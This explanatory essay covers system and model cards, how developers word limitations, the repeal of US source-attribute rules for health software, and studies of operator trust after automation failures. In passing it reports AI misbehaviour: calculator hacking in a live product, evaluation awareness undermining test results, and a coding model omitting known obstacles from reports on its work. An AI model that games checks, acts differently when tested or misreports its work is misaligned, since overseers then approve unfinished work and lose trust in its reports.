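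The same model can misbehave at very different rates in different settings. For example, calculator hacking was far more common in OpenAI's live product than in its replay of old conversations, mostly because the software around the model differed.

System cards are meant to cover more than the model. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, Meta formalised the idea by arguing that risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues divide a typical card into four parts: an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and limitations. They consider the limitations most useful to an organisation adopting the system, because it can respond by adding guardrails or having a person check certain outputs.

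The names of these documents don't reliably indicate what they contain. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards that report many safety tests, while Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Microsoft's "transparency notes" serve a similar purpose, and Google uses the term "model card".

System cards can also be very long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading. The longest of OpenAI's was GPT-6 Astra's. The documents were hard to compare because developers run different tests, or run the same test with different settings. Campsie and colleagues tried condensing the most useful parts of each into a format like a Pokémon card. That might help someone choose between models, but summaries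 tend to leave out failures that occur only under narrow conditions.

A system card, however long, describes only the developer's product. A hospital that builds an assistant on someone else's model adds its own instructions, patient records and screens. Unless the hospital tests that combination and writes up the results, no document describes the system its staff use.

### How developers word their limitations

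A deployer reading a limitation statement needs to know when the failure happens, how often, what it leads to and what to do about it. Current statements from the leading developers often include only some of this information.

One of the better descriptions of a failure mode is in OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that sorts content according to a written policy. The report says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform the model, and that a platform dealing with more complex risks may do better to train one. This gives clear advice and loosely describes when the model falls short, but it doesn't include the size of the gap. A platform would want to know that before labelling tens of thousands of examples, since a one-point improvement might not be worth the effort.

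In the September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones. It then describes its own response of usage policies and filters on prompts and images. A newspaper's picture editor would find no guidance in the passage on how to recognise such an image, and no figure for how often one gets through. However, the passage concerns misuse of a system that works well, which is a large part of what frontier developers use system cards to discuss.

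According to Campsie and colleagues, Anthropic warns that evaluation awareness makes its test results a less reliable guide to real behaviour. An operator can therefore put less weight on the good results, but the warning doesn't help her decide which of today's outputs to check.

The finding about GPT-6.2's reports is more useful to her because it describes when the failure happens (when the model reports on its work) and what the model does (leaves out known obstacles). She can work out from this that she may approve unfinished work, and she can check the test logs as well as the model's account of them. But "more likely than the previous model" is hard to act on without a rate, because a rise from 1 in 1,000 reports to 2 in 1,000 calls for much less checking than a rise from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10.

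### A card with operating figures

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method can't find new ones. The classifier is meant to find those. It gives each image a risk score. Kumari writes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the score helps human reviewers decide what to look at first.

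*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. It missed about 39 in every 100 images tagged as Black and 10 to 16 in every 100 for the other groups, so an image tagged as Black was between two and a half and four times as likely to get through. How well these results carry over to real uploads depends on how closely the test images resemble them and how accurate the race tags are, since OpenAI had to estimate race.

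ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

Some published figures also cover false alarms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. OpenAI also states that flagged images are about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the first estimate. If the number of true finds stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52%, the share of correct flags must rise by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

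The results from early partners can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The media company fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures how often such flags are correct. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, so it missed 10%. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends partly on what the company bans people for.

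OpenAI also explains in the card why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (again, invented numbers). In a test set where half the images are abusive, more than 99% of its flags will be correct. In a million uploads of which 100 are abusive, the same classifier will catch 85 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. A reviewer who had read only the test result would see so many wrong flags that she would think the classifier had broken.

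Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such figures help platforms decide where to set the threshold for flagging an image and when to bring in human reviewers. In the same example, suppose lowering the threshold raises the number of abusive images caught from 85 to 92 and the number of false flags from 1,000 to 3,000. Reviewers would then have to check nearly 300 more images for each additional abusive one they found. A platform might well consider that worthwhile, but it needs both error rates to make the choice sensibly and hire the right number of reviewers.

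The figures on race are harder to act on. A reviewer can't make up for the gap by being more careful, because the missed images never reach her. The platform has to respond, for example by lowering the threshold for everyone or relying more on reports from users. OpenAI could also try to fix the classifier, and Rodriguez and colleagues think the company should be expected to.

The people praising the card aren't entirely detached. Camille François of ROOST, a launch partner, co-wrote the article with Rodriguez and Margaret Mitchell, who led the original work on model cards. But the figures they highlight are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes their praise for its candour easier to believe. No other developer of such a classifier has published a card, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's gap is unusually large.

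Several of the same people had described in April what happens when safety teams lack information about failures. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that these teams set thresholds wrongly, assign reviewers to the wrong material and lose confidence in their tools. In their experience, organisations "routinely give up on child safety tools" because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them, though the paper doesn't give a count. If they are right, leaving failures undocumented doesn't preserve trust in child safety tools, and can lead organisations to bypass them completely by abandoning them.

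### The parts of a usable limitation statement

Suppose a company sells software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts a summary for the doctor to sign. Its manual includes the sentence "Summaries may be inaccurate in some cases." This is true of every such product, and a doctor can't act on it. The table shows what the company could have written instead. All the details and numbers are invented.

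| Part | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A relative or carer speaks during the appointment. |
| Observed behaviour | The summary lists a medicine that the relative takes as if the patient took it. |
| Measured rate and test size | 18 of 240 recordings with a relative present (7.5%), compared with 3 of 600 without one (0.5%). |
| Consequence | A doctor may withhold or change a treatment because of a drug the patient doesn't take. |
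| Sign | The summary includes a medicine that is missing from the patient's pharmacy record. |
| Advised response | Before signing, compare the two lists and ask the patient about any extra medicine. |
| Version and date | Version 3.2, test of 4 March 2026. |

The error rate for patients who come alone matters as much as the rate for those who bring a relative. If the doctor knows only that the software makes mistakes with relatives present, she may become suspicious of every summary. If she also knows that the rate is 0.5% when the patient comes alone, she can relax somewhat about those summaries. If her clinic has 40 appointments a day and a relative speaks at ten of them, she should expect nearly four such errors in a five-day week from the appointments where a relative speaks, and fewer than one from the rest.

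She also needs the test size. With 18 errors in 240 recordings, the error rate is 7.5% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 12%. With 3 errors in 40 recordings, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 3% to 20%.

A developer that has done a failure mode and effects analysis already has much of this material, because the analysis rates each failure on its consequences, how often it happens and how likely it is to be noticed. The developer usually still has to translate a detection rating of 8 into something a doctor can look for.

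Explaining how to recognize a failure can be difficult, and the model card template has no prompt for it. Some failures leave no sign in the output. For example, when a coding agent omits an obstacle from its report, the report reads like one from a job that went smoothly. In such cases, the developer should say so and advise the operator to check independent evidence, such as the test log, whenever the condition that triggers the failure is present.

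The advice also has to be quick enough to follow. Comparing two lists of medicines takes perhaps half a minute. If the manual told the doctor to replay the whole recording, it would be faster to write the summary herself, and a busy doctor would more likely just sign without checking. Advice like that mainly protects the company, which can point to it after something goes wrong.

### Getting the statement to the operator

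A separate document has room for every part of the statement, along with the test methods. But the person who reads it may work in purchasing or legal, and may have read it months before anyone used the software. ROOST has tried to address this in Coop, its free tool for reviewing flagged content, by including a place for a model card alongside every outside classifier that a team connects. If the developer has supplied no information, the team sees the empty fields.

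Training reaches the operators themselves. It is a good way to teach them to recognise a failure, because they can practise on real examples and find out which ones they missed. But training happens on particular days, so someone who joins in June may have missed the March session, and everyone who attended will remember what they learned about version 3.2 after the clinic has moved to 3.3.

A standing notice, such as a line under every answer saying that the AI can make mistakes, is always visible and never goes out of date. But because it's the same on every output, it can't help anyone tell a good output from a bad one. With the eye scans, the clinician needed to be much more cautious about one of the two scanners, and a standing notice would at best have made her a bit more cautious about both.

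A warning on the case at hand can make that distinction if the software can detect the triggering condition. This would have been easy with the eye scans, because the software only needed to know the make of the scanner. It would be impossible with the abuse images that OpenAI's classifier misses, because software that could recognise them would already have flagged them.

Warnings also take up attention, and more of it is wasted when failures are rare. A warning on every Spectralis scan would have been justified almost half the time. If the summary software showed a warning whenever a relative spoke, the doctor would see ten a day, and 37 out of every 40 would be about a good summary. She would soon start clicking them away, like the nurses with too many patient monitors. It would be better for the software to check the summary against the pharmacy record and warn her only when a medicine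 is missing from the record, so that she sees fewer warnings and a larger share of them are justified.

Most deployers will need more than one channel, so when the developer fixes a fault, someone has to find and remove every mention of it in the manual, the training slides and the warning rules. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each hazard a public identifier, an "AI Safety Hazard ID", modelled on the CVE numbers that engineers use for software security flaws. A hospital could then search for the identifier to find each place it had used it. They also want developers to publish limitations in a form that software can read, so that some of these updates could be automated.

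It's a sensible idea, although it's harder to judge whether a failure has been fixed in an AI system than in most software. A security patch usually either closes the hole or doesn't. DeepMind's retrained system still made a few errors on Spectralis scans, and somebody would have had to decide whether they were rare enough to remove the warning.

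## Are the documents complete, and does anyone use them?

Real model cards are often closer to "Summaries may be inaccurate in some cases" than to the seven-part statement for the appointment software, and some contain nothing specific about safety. The US government recently dropped a rule that required similar documents for health software, partly because it had seen no evidence that anyone opened them.

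### What audits of model cards have found

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Of the 500, 498 had a model card of some kind, but only 376, about three-quarters, had any fields specifically about safety.

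The researchers also searched the cards for words from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency. They found at least one term about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in 256, and about bias in 183, which is fewer than two in five of all the cards searched.

A keyword search is a crude test, though. It would count a card that says "We have not tested this model for bias" as mentioning bias, just like a card with error rates for eight groups of people. It can also miss a precise warning that contains none of the listed words. If DeepMind had written only "Do not use this system on Spectralis scans", the search would probably have missed it.

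Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model, which failures it observed, or what kinds of attack make the model less safe. A deployer can't reproduce the problem from such a disclaimer or work out whether it affects her product. Chae and colleagues cite several earlier researchers, including Liang and colleagues (2024), who made the point that developers can skip the sections on bias, risks and limitations and often leave them thin.

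The company that wrote a model card predicted the card's safety content better than the model's popularity or technical features did. Cards from Meta and Google contained relatively many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively few. Comparing models by the number of limitations on their cards is therefore risky. A longer list may mean that a model fails in more ways, or that its developer looked harder and was more candid. A hospital that chose the model with the shortest list could easily get an untested one.

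Cards also tend to leave out where a model's behavior came from. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another. If the first model invents function names for obscure software libraries, the second may learn to do the same. A deployer who knew about the connection could look up the first model's known failures and test the second for them. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these connections in any standard way, and they propose a "safety card" that would start with the model's ancestry.

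Sometimes the information exists but the card doesn't mention it. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so a programmer could read everything that came with a model and still not know the policy existed. Because of this omission, Chae and colleagues left it out when they counted acceptable use policies, which set out what people may not do with a model. They found such policies for 106 of the 500 models. Counting Alibaba's policy would nearly double that total, since 96 of the models were Qwen.

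Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, studied far fewer cards but read them more closely. They compiled a list of 43 things a developer should document, drawing on 26 guidelines about AI ethics, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards, and ten actual cards. They noted which of the 43 appeared in each source. They chose five of the ten cards at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and the other five from the 30 models trending most on Hugging Face in early 2025.

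All ten cards described the quality of the model's training or evaluation. Only six assessed the risks of using the model: four of the five praised cards and two of the five trending ones. With so few cards, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But the praised cards should be close to the best available, yet one of them had no risk assessment.

Puhlfürß and colleagues found few descriptions of the factors that affect a model's performance, such as lighting, and the ones they found were brief. This is the most worrying finding for operators, because without such descriptions a reader may learn that a model makes mistakes but not when to expect them.

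They also checked only whether a card mentioned each topic, so one vague sentence could count as a risk assessment. Their figures, like the keyword counts, therefore probably make the cards look more useful than they are.

Both studies cover models on a public sharing site. System cards from the biggest commercial developers can have the opposite problem of being too long. They may well include the limitation an operator needs to know about, but she is likely to give up before she reaches it.

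### Do people read a card before choosing a model?

Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and its documentation, though one might expect better-documented models to be more popular if programmers chose models partly by their documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained, and the researchers conclude that user demand isn't driving what developers write.

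This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample includes only the 500 most popular models. Good documentation might help a model get into the top 500 but make little difference to its rank once there. Download counts also wouldn't show whether people who chose a model for its abilities then used the card to decide what to guard against.

Asking people directly gives a much more favorable picture. In a letter to the federal health department, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies (California Department of Justice, 2026). The coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members. About 90% rated transparency about AI as important, and support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limitations and risks.

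It is unsurprising that the respondents called transparency important. People who join a coalition on health AI and answer its survey are likely to care about the subject more than most, and saying so commits them to nothing. A better question would have been when they last rejected a tool, or changed how they used it, because of something they read in its documentation.

Bonta's office has also been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they deal with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they buy. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated important details as proprietary. This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information. But the inquiry began more than two years before federal rules required vendors to supply that information,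 so it is weak evidence of what hospitals did once they had it.

### The US rule on health software

Those federal rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in one of Medicare's payment programmes. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having it, so a condition of certification affects nearly all of them.

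ONC published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From the start of 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users facts called "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), there were 31, including the tool's intended use, its known risks and limits, the data behind it, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that they also covered out-of-scope uses, and that developers had to write in plain language. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

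Less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed to abolish it. The proposal, HTI-5, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December, relied heavily on reports from software developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local patients. It concluded that its earlier assumption that the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians "was incorrect".

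ONC had other reasons too. Developers complained that the requirement burdened innovation and applied only to certified software, while many other technology companies sold similar tools without having to comply. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. It also pointed to a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review what they had done under the previous administration's order on AI.

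The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. A hospital that gets source attributes for the sepsis alert in its record software but not for a rival product can't compare the two. But this is a better reason to extend the requirement than to abolish it, and Bonta objects to setting standards by the "lowest common denominator".

The whole proposal, which covered much more than AI, drew over 6,400 comments. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were. In a letter hosted by the American Academy of Family Physicians, AAFP (2026), a group called the Alliance asked ONC not to remove the requirements without giving users another way to get the information. If ONC did keep them, the Alliance wanted it to ask users which parts were useful and publish the answers.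 Bonta similarly argued that if some clinicians find the documents hard to use, ONC should improve them.

Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that some hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would have to vet AI tools themselves. The developer now tests its tool once and writes up the results for every customer. Without that write-up, each hospital would have to ask for the results or run its own tests, and a small rural hospital may have nobody who can do either.

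ONC scaled back many other parts of the proposal. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed 14. It still removed every source attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage risks. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Among its reasons, ONC again cited developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

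Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) covers the broader complaint that the rule moves costs from developers to their customers. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for the functions it is removing from certification, and that if developers keep charging for them, customers may now be able to see what each one costs. Seeing the price could help a hospital decide whether to pay for a reporting feature. It would help less with source attributes, because a hospital that doesn't know how a tool fails can't easily judge what the missing information would be worth.

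ONC also assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than pass them on directly as lower prices, so a hospital that has to do more of its own vetting can't count on a discount to pay for it. ONC writes in the opening of its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it expects providers to benefit in other ways, from developers having more time for their needs and from more competition. It may also return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

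### From "rarely opened" to "not useful"

ONC wrote that it had no *public* evidence of anyone opening the source attributes, which would also be true if thousands of people had opened them and no one had published a count. Software companies could presumably have logged how often users opened the pages. For some other requirements in the same proposal, ONC did count how many certified products supported them (54 of 707 for care plans), but that measures what developers offer, not what clinicians use.

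The main sources also had a financial stake in the answer. ONC cites a letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for companies that make health record software, and those companies had to pay for compliance. They may still be right, since a nurse with a sepsis alert on her screen and a sick patient in front of her plausibly won't stop to read about the training data.

But the information may have been hard to find. HIMSS notes that developers could supply it through "direct display, drill down, or link out", so it might appear next to the alert or several clicks away. According to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, ONC had also dropped a proposal that would have required the software to indicate clearly when another company's source attributes were unavailable. A clinician who looked for them once and found nothing might reasonably never have looked again. If few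 people read a page because it is hard to find, moving it would be easier to try than abolishing it.

Counting how many bedside nurses and doctors read the documents may also have been the wrong way to measure whether they are used, because hospitals usually choose tools in a purchasing or safety committee. When ONC introduced the requirement, it expected most of the benefit to come from hospitals choosing more accurate tools. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years as hospitals moved to more sensitive models.

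Counting how often people open a document can understate its effect. Suppose a hospital's clinicians see 200,000 sepsis alerts a year, and the five members of its committee each read the source attributes once before the purchase. A log would show five openings, or one for every 40,000 alerts. If the committee learned from the page that the developer tested the tool only on adults, and so kept it switched off in the children's ward, those five openings would have changed the care of every child there.

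Bonta's letter includes a case in which a buyer was better placed than a clinician to spot the problem. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs to estimate medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed.

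A doctor who sees one patient's score has almost no chance of noticing this. A buyer who reads that the tool's output is a prediction of cost has a much better chance, and HIMSS lists output among the source attributes. She would still have to realise that cost doesn't always match need, and that the mismatch is greater for some groups than for others.

Hospital compliance staff are also likely readers. Federal law requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. The source attributes included whether a tool used specific demographic data, so a compliance officer could have found much of what she needed on the page. She would need to look only once for each tool or new version.

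The requirement was also too new to have had much effect. The EHR Association sent its letter on 16 April 2025, 15 weeks after the source attributes became compulsory. ONC published its proposal in December, when the attributes had been available for less than 12 months, and complained that it had found no published research showing better decisions. Researchers would have struggled to design a study, collect the data and publish the results in that time. Many hospitals probably also had a sepsis alert already and no plans to buy another that year. ONC had estimated the benefit over ten years, so a real benefit could have gone undetected in the first year.

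Documents can also help before anyone reads them. A developer that has to describe how it validated a tool may notice that it never tested the tool on children, and then do so. Once the developer has published a figure, a regulator can check it. Bonta mentions a 2024 settlement between Texas's attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. Such cases are presumably easier to bring when the claims are written in a standard form. Neither effect would show up in a log of page views, although a developer that expects no readers may also write less carefully.

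Supporters of source attributes have a gap in their own evidence, however. Bonta's letter doesn't cite a hospital that rejected a tool or changed its settings after reading a model card, although such an example would have helped his case. He reports that the Coalition for Health AI deployed its model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. This suggests that hospitals want such documents enough to adopt them voluntarily, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a different decision because of them.

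The usefulness of the source attributes is unproven, and ONC went too far when it called its earlier assumption incorrect. Whether an unproven requirement should stay depends partly on its cost. HHS, the federal health department, estimates that the final rule will save more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers all the changes, most of which are unrelated to AI. Source attributes should be fairly cheap for developers that have tested their tools properly. They cost more for developers that haven't done the tests, whose customers most need the information.

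Vendors and hospitals could find out fairly easily whether people use the documentation and whether it affects their decisions. Vendors could log the job title of each person who opens it, counting purchasing committee members separately from nurses. Hospitals could record, for each tool they consider, whether the documentation changed their decision to buy it or how they set it up. A stronger test would be to give the documentation to a random half of purchasing committees and compare the two groups' choices.

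After 28 December, vendors can keep or withdraw their source attribute pages, though National Law Review advises them to check whether customer contracts, medical device rules or anti-discrimination law still require disclosure. If some vendors withdraw the pages, researchers could compare decisions at hospitals that lost them with decisions at hospitals that still have them. But vendors with good test results have more reason to keep publishing, so the hospitals that still have the pages might also have better tools, which could affect their decisions whether or not anyone reads the pages.

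## What do operators do after they see a system fail?

Operators who never read a model card still learn about failure modes by watching the system fail. A failure may lower their trust in the system, make them check it more often or lead them to stop using it, but in experiments these reactions don't always occur together.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators respond to faults in the early 1990s, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which participants ran the plant and could leave its three controllers on automatic or take over by hand. Participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A fault changed their trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred.

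Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the trust ratings. It appears in a report for the US Air Force by Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, who wanted to predict how far pilots would trust a cockpit aid:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t−1)

t is the current trial and t−1 is the one before it. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is the operator and automation's combined result as a percentage of the best possible result. Fault size runs from 1 to 4, where 4 means the controller missed the operator's setting by about 35%.

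Suppose performance stays at 80%. Without faults, trust settles at 9.1. A fault of size 4 that lasts for one trial brings it down to 6.2. On the next trial it is back up to 8.6, and then it creeps up to 8.8 and 8.9. If the fault never clears, trust sinks to about 5.0. (In a real plant, performance would probably drop as well, and trust would fall further.)

Most of the lost trust therefore returns after one good trial, and the rest takes longer because trust after each trial depends partly on trust after the one before. Adding data from two trials back didn't improve the equation's fit, so Moray concluded that these operators looked back only one trial. They were new to the plant, though, and a tenth failure has the same effect in the equation as a first.

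Whether operators used the automation depended on their self-confidence and their bias for or against automation, as well as their trust in it. In Lee's second experiment, a model combining these three factors accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Someone who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if she thinks she would do worse by hand. In the fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, so a failure can change how closely someone watches a system even if she keeps using it.

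Operators may also be slower to return to automation than to leave it. In the simulated plant, they could take over effectively from a faulty controller, but sometimes failed to switch to automatic control when they had trouble running the plant by hand. Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, suggested to Raeth and Reising that a pilot who can do the job herself will switch off a failed aid quickly but be slower to switch it back on after it recovers. If so, after a developer fixes a fault, use may recover more slowly than the equation predicts for trust.

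### When people abandon an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people can earn less by abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err. In five experiments, they had people predict outcomes such as how well MBA applicants would do on the course. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they had been. Others saw a human's forecasts, both kinds or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's.

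Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the model perform, so the difference wasn't due to some people disliking algorithms from the start. Participants were less forgiving of the model's mistakes than of a human's, so many rejected the better forecaster.

The pasteurisation operators had many more trials to regain their trust. Participants in the forecasting studies made a single choice about what to rely on, so the experiments can't show how long their aversion would have lasted if they had kept seeing the model's results.

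In a follow-up published in 2018, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. They were much more willing to use the model, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly, and their forecasts were better as a result. This is a good argument for making individual outputs easy to override. An operator who can correct one bad recommendation has less reason to bypass the whole system, although her corrections may sometimes make good recommendations worse.

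In other experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, with ordinary people giving advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants generally hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes, so the results are compatible. People may start out willing to take an algorithm's advice and become much less willing once they see it err. Experienced forecasters in the same research relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which reduced their accuracy.

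Some people keep using automation while it is failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews Riley's experiments from the 1990s, in which participants sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. The share of students using the automation didn't fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them used the automation the whole time it was failing.

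The student result is weaker evidence than it looks because only about 35% of the students were using the automation under normal conditions. Those most inclined to reject it may already have done so. The pilot result is more worrying because pilots work with automation for a living. Lee and See attribute their greater reliance to this familiarity. A pilot who has seen many aids recover from a glitch may wait for the next one to recover too.

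Workload probably matters too. Riley's participants increased their use of the automation to 50% when they had more to do, and a busy operator may keep using a system she no longer trusts because she can't do its job on top of her own. Mistakes in sorting letters are also harmless. Riley found signs that people rely less on automation that has proved unreliable when a mistake would have more serious consequences, so the same pilots might have switched off a failing aid sooner in a dangerous situation.

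### Why some failures cost more trust than others

Operators judge a system harshly when it gets something easy wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. People whose aid erred on easy cases trusted it less than people whose aid erred only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult cases, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

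An operator who sees an AI system fail at an easy task has much less reason to expect it to fail at hard ones than she would with a colleague. A language model can solve a difficult mathematics problem and then miscount the items in a list. Operators can also recognise mistakes on easy tasks without help, but they may never find out about the difficult cases that the system got wrong, so the mistakes they remember could be a poor sample of the ones it makes.

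In another experiment with a simulated plant, any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even if it didn't affect how well the plant ran.

Confident mistakes are especially damaging to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers invented the facts behind the questions because people in an earlier version had looked up the answers.

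One group saw useful confidence scores throughout. A second group saw useful scores on ten questions, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then useful scores on 45 more questions. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the five confident errors, the second group earned 4.0 cents per question, nearly a quarter less than the first group's 5.2 cents.

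Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. In the table, earnings are for the period after the errors, and the other columns compare results up to question 40 with results from the last 20 questions.

| Confident errors | Earnings per question | Average bet, up to question 40 / after | Correct judgements, up to question 40 / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.6¢ / 6.8¢ | 92% / 92% |
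| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.2¢ / 6.4¢ | 87% / 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ / 5.9¢ | 84% / 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ / 5.3¢ | 86% / 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ / 5.5¢ | 80% / 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.6¢ / 5.8¢ | 72% / 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error could have been chance. Bets stopped falling after five errors, but people who saw seven or nine became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgement later improved a good deal while their bets hardly changed, so they seem to have relearned how to judge the system's answers before they were willing to bet more money on them.

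How the researchers generated the scores helps explain why the damage was so large. In the normal questions, right answers scored between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so anyone who noticed this could safely accept every answer above 55%. The confident errors broke that rule. It held again afterwards, but participants couldn't know that, and those who ignored high scores lost their best way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

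The system could also mislead people by giving correct answers with low confidence scores. Five such answers reduced bets less than five confident errors did, but lowered earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question. Participants played for pennies in sessions that averaged 6.7 minutes, so the study shows that trust can stay low for 45 questions, but not whether an operator would still be wary a week later.

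Lee and See give another reason why some trust survives a failure. Trust is fragile if it depends on only one thing, such as a good record, and more durable if the person also understands how the system works and what its designers intended it for. The players in the betting game had only the record. A clinician who knows that DeepMind's labelling network was trained on Topcon scans can make sense of a bad referral from a Spectralis scan and still trust referrals from Topcon scans. A run of bad referrals from Topcon scans should worry her more, because it contradicts her understanding of the system.

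### Failures that teach operators to check

Lower trust is useful if it makes people check the right things. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something malfunctioned, an automated aid diagnosed the cause and offered to carry out the repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had already spent about four hours learning the system and how to manage its faults without the aid. The researchers had also warned them all that the aid wasn't perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

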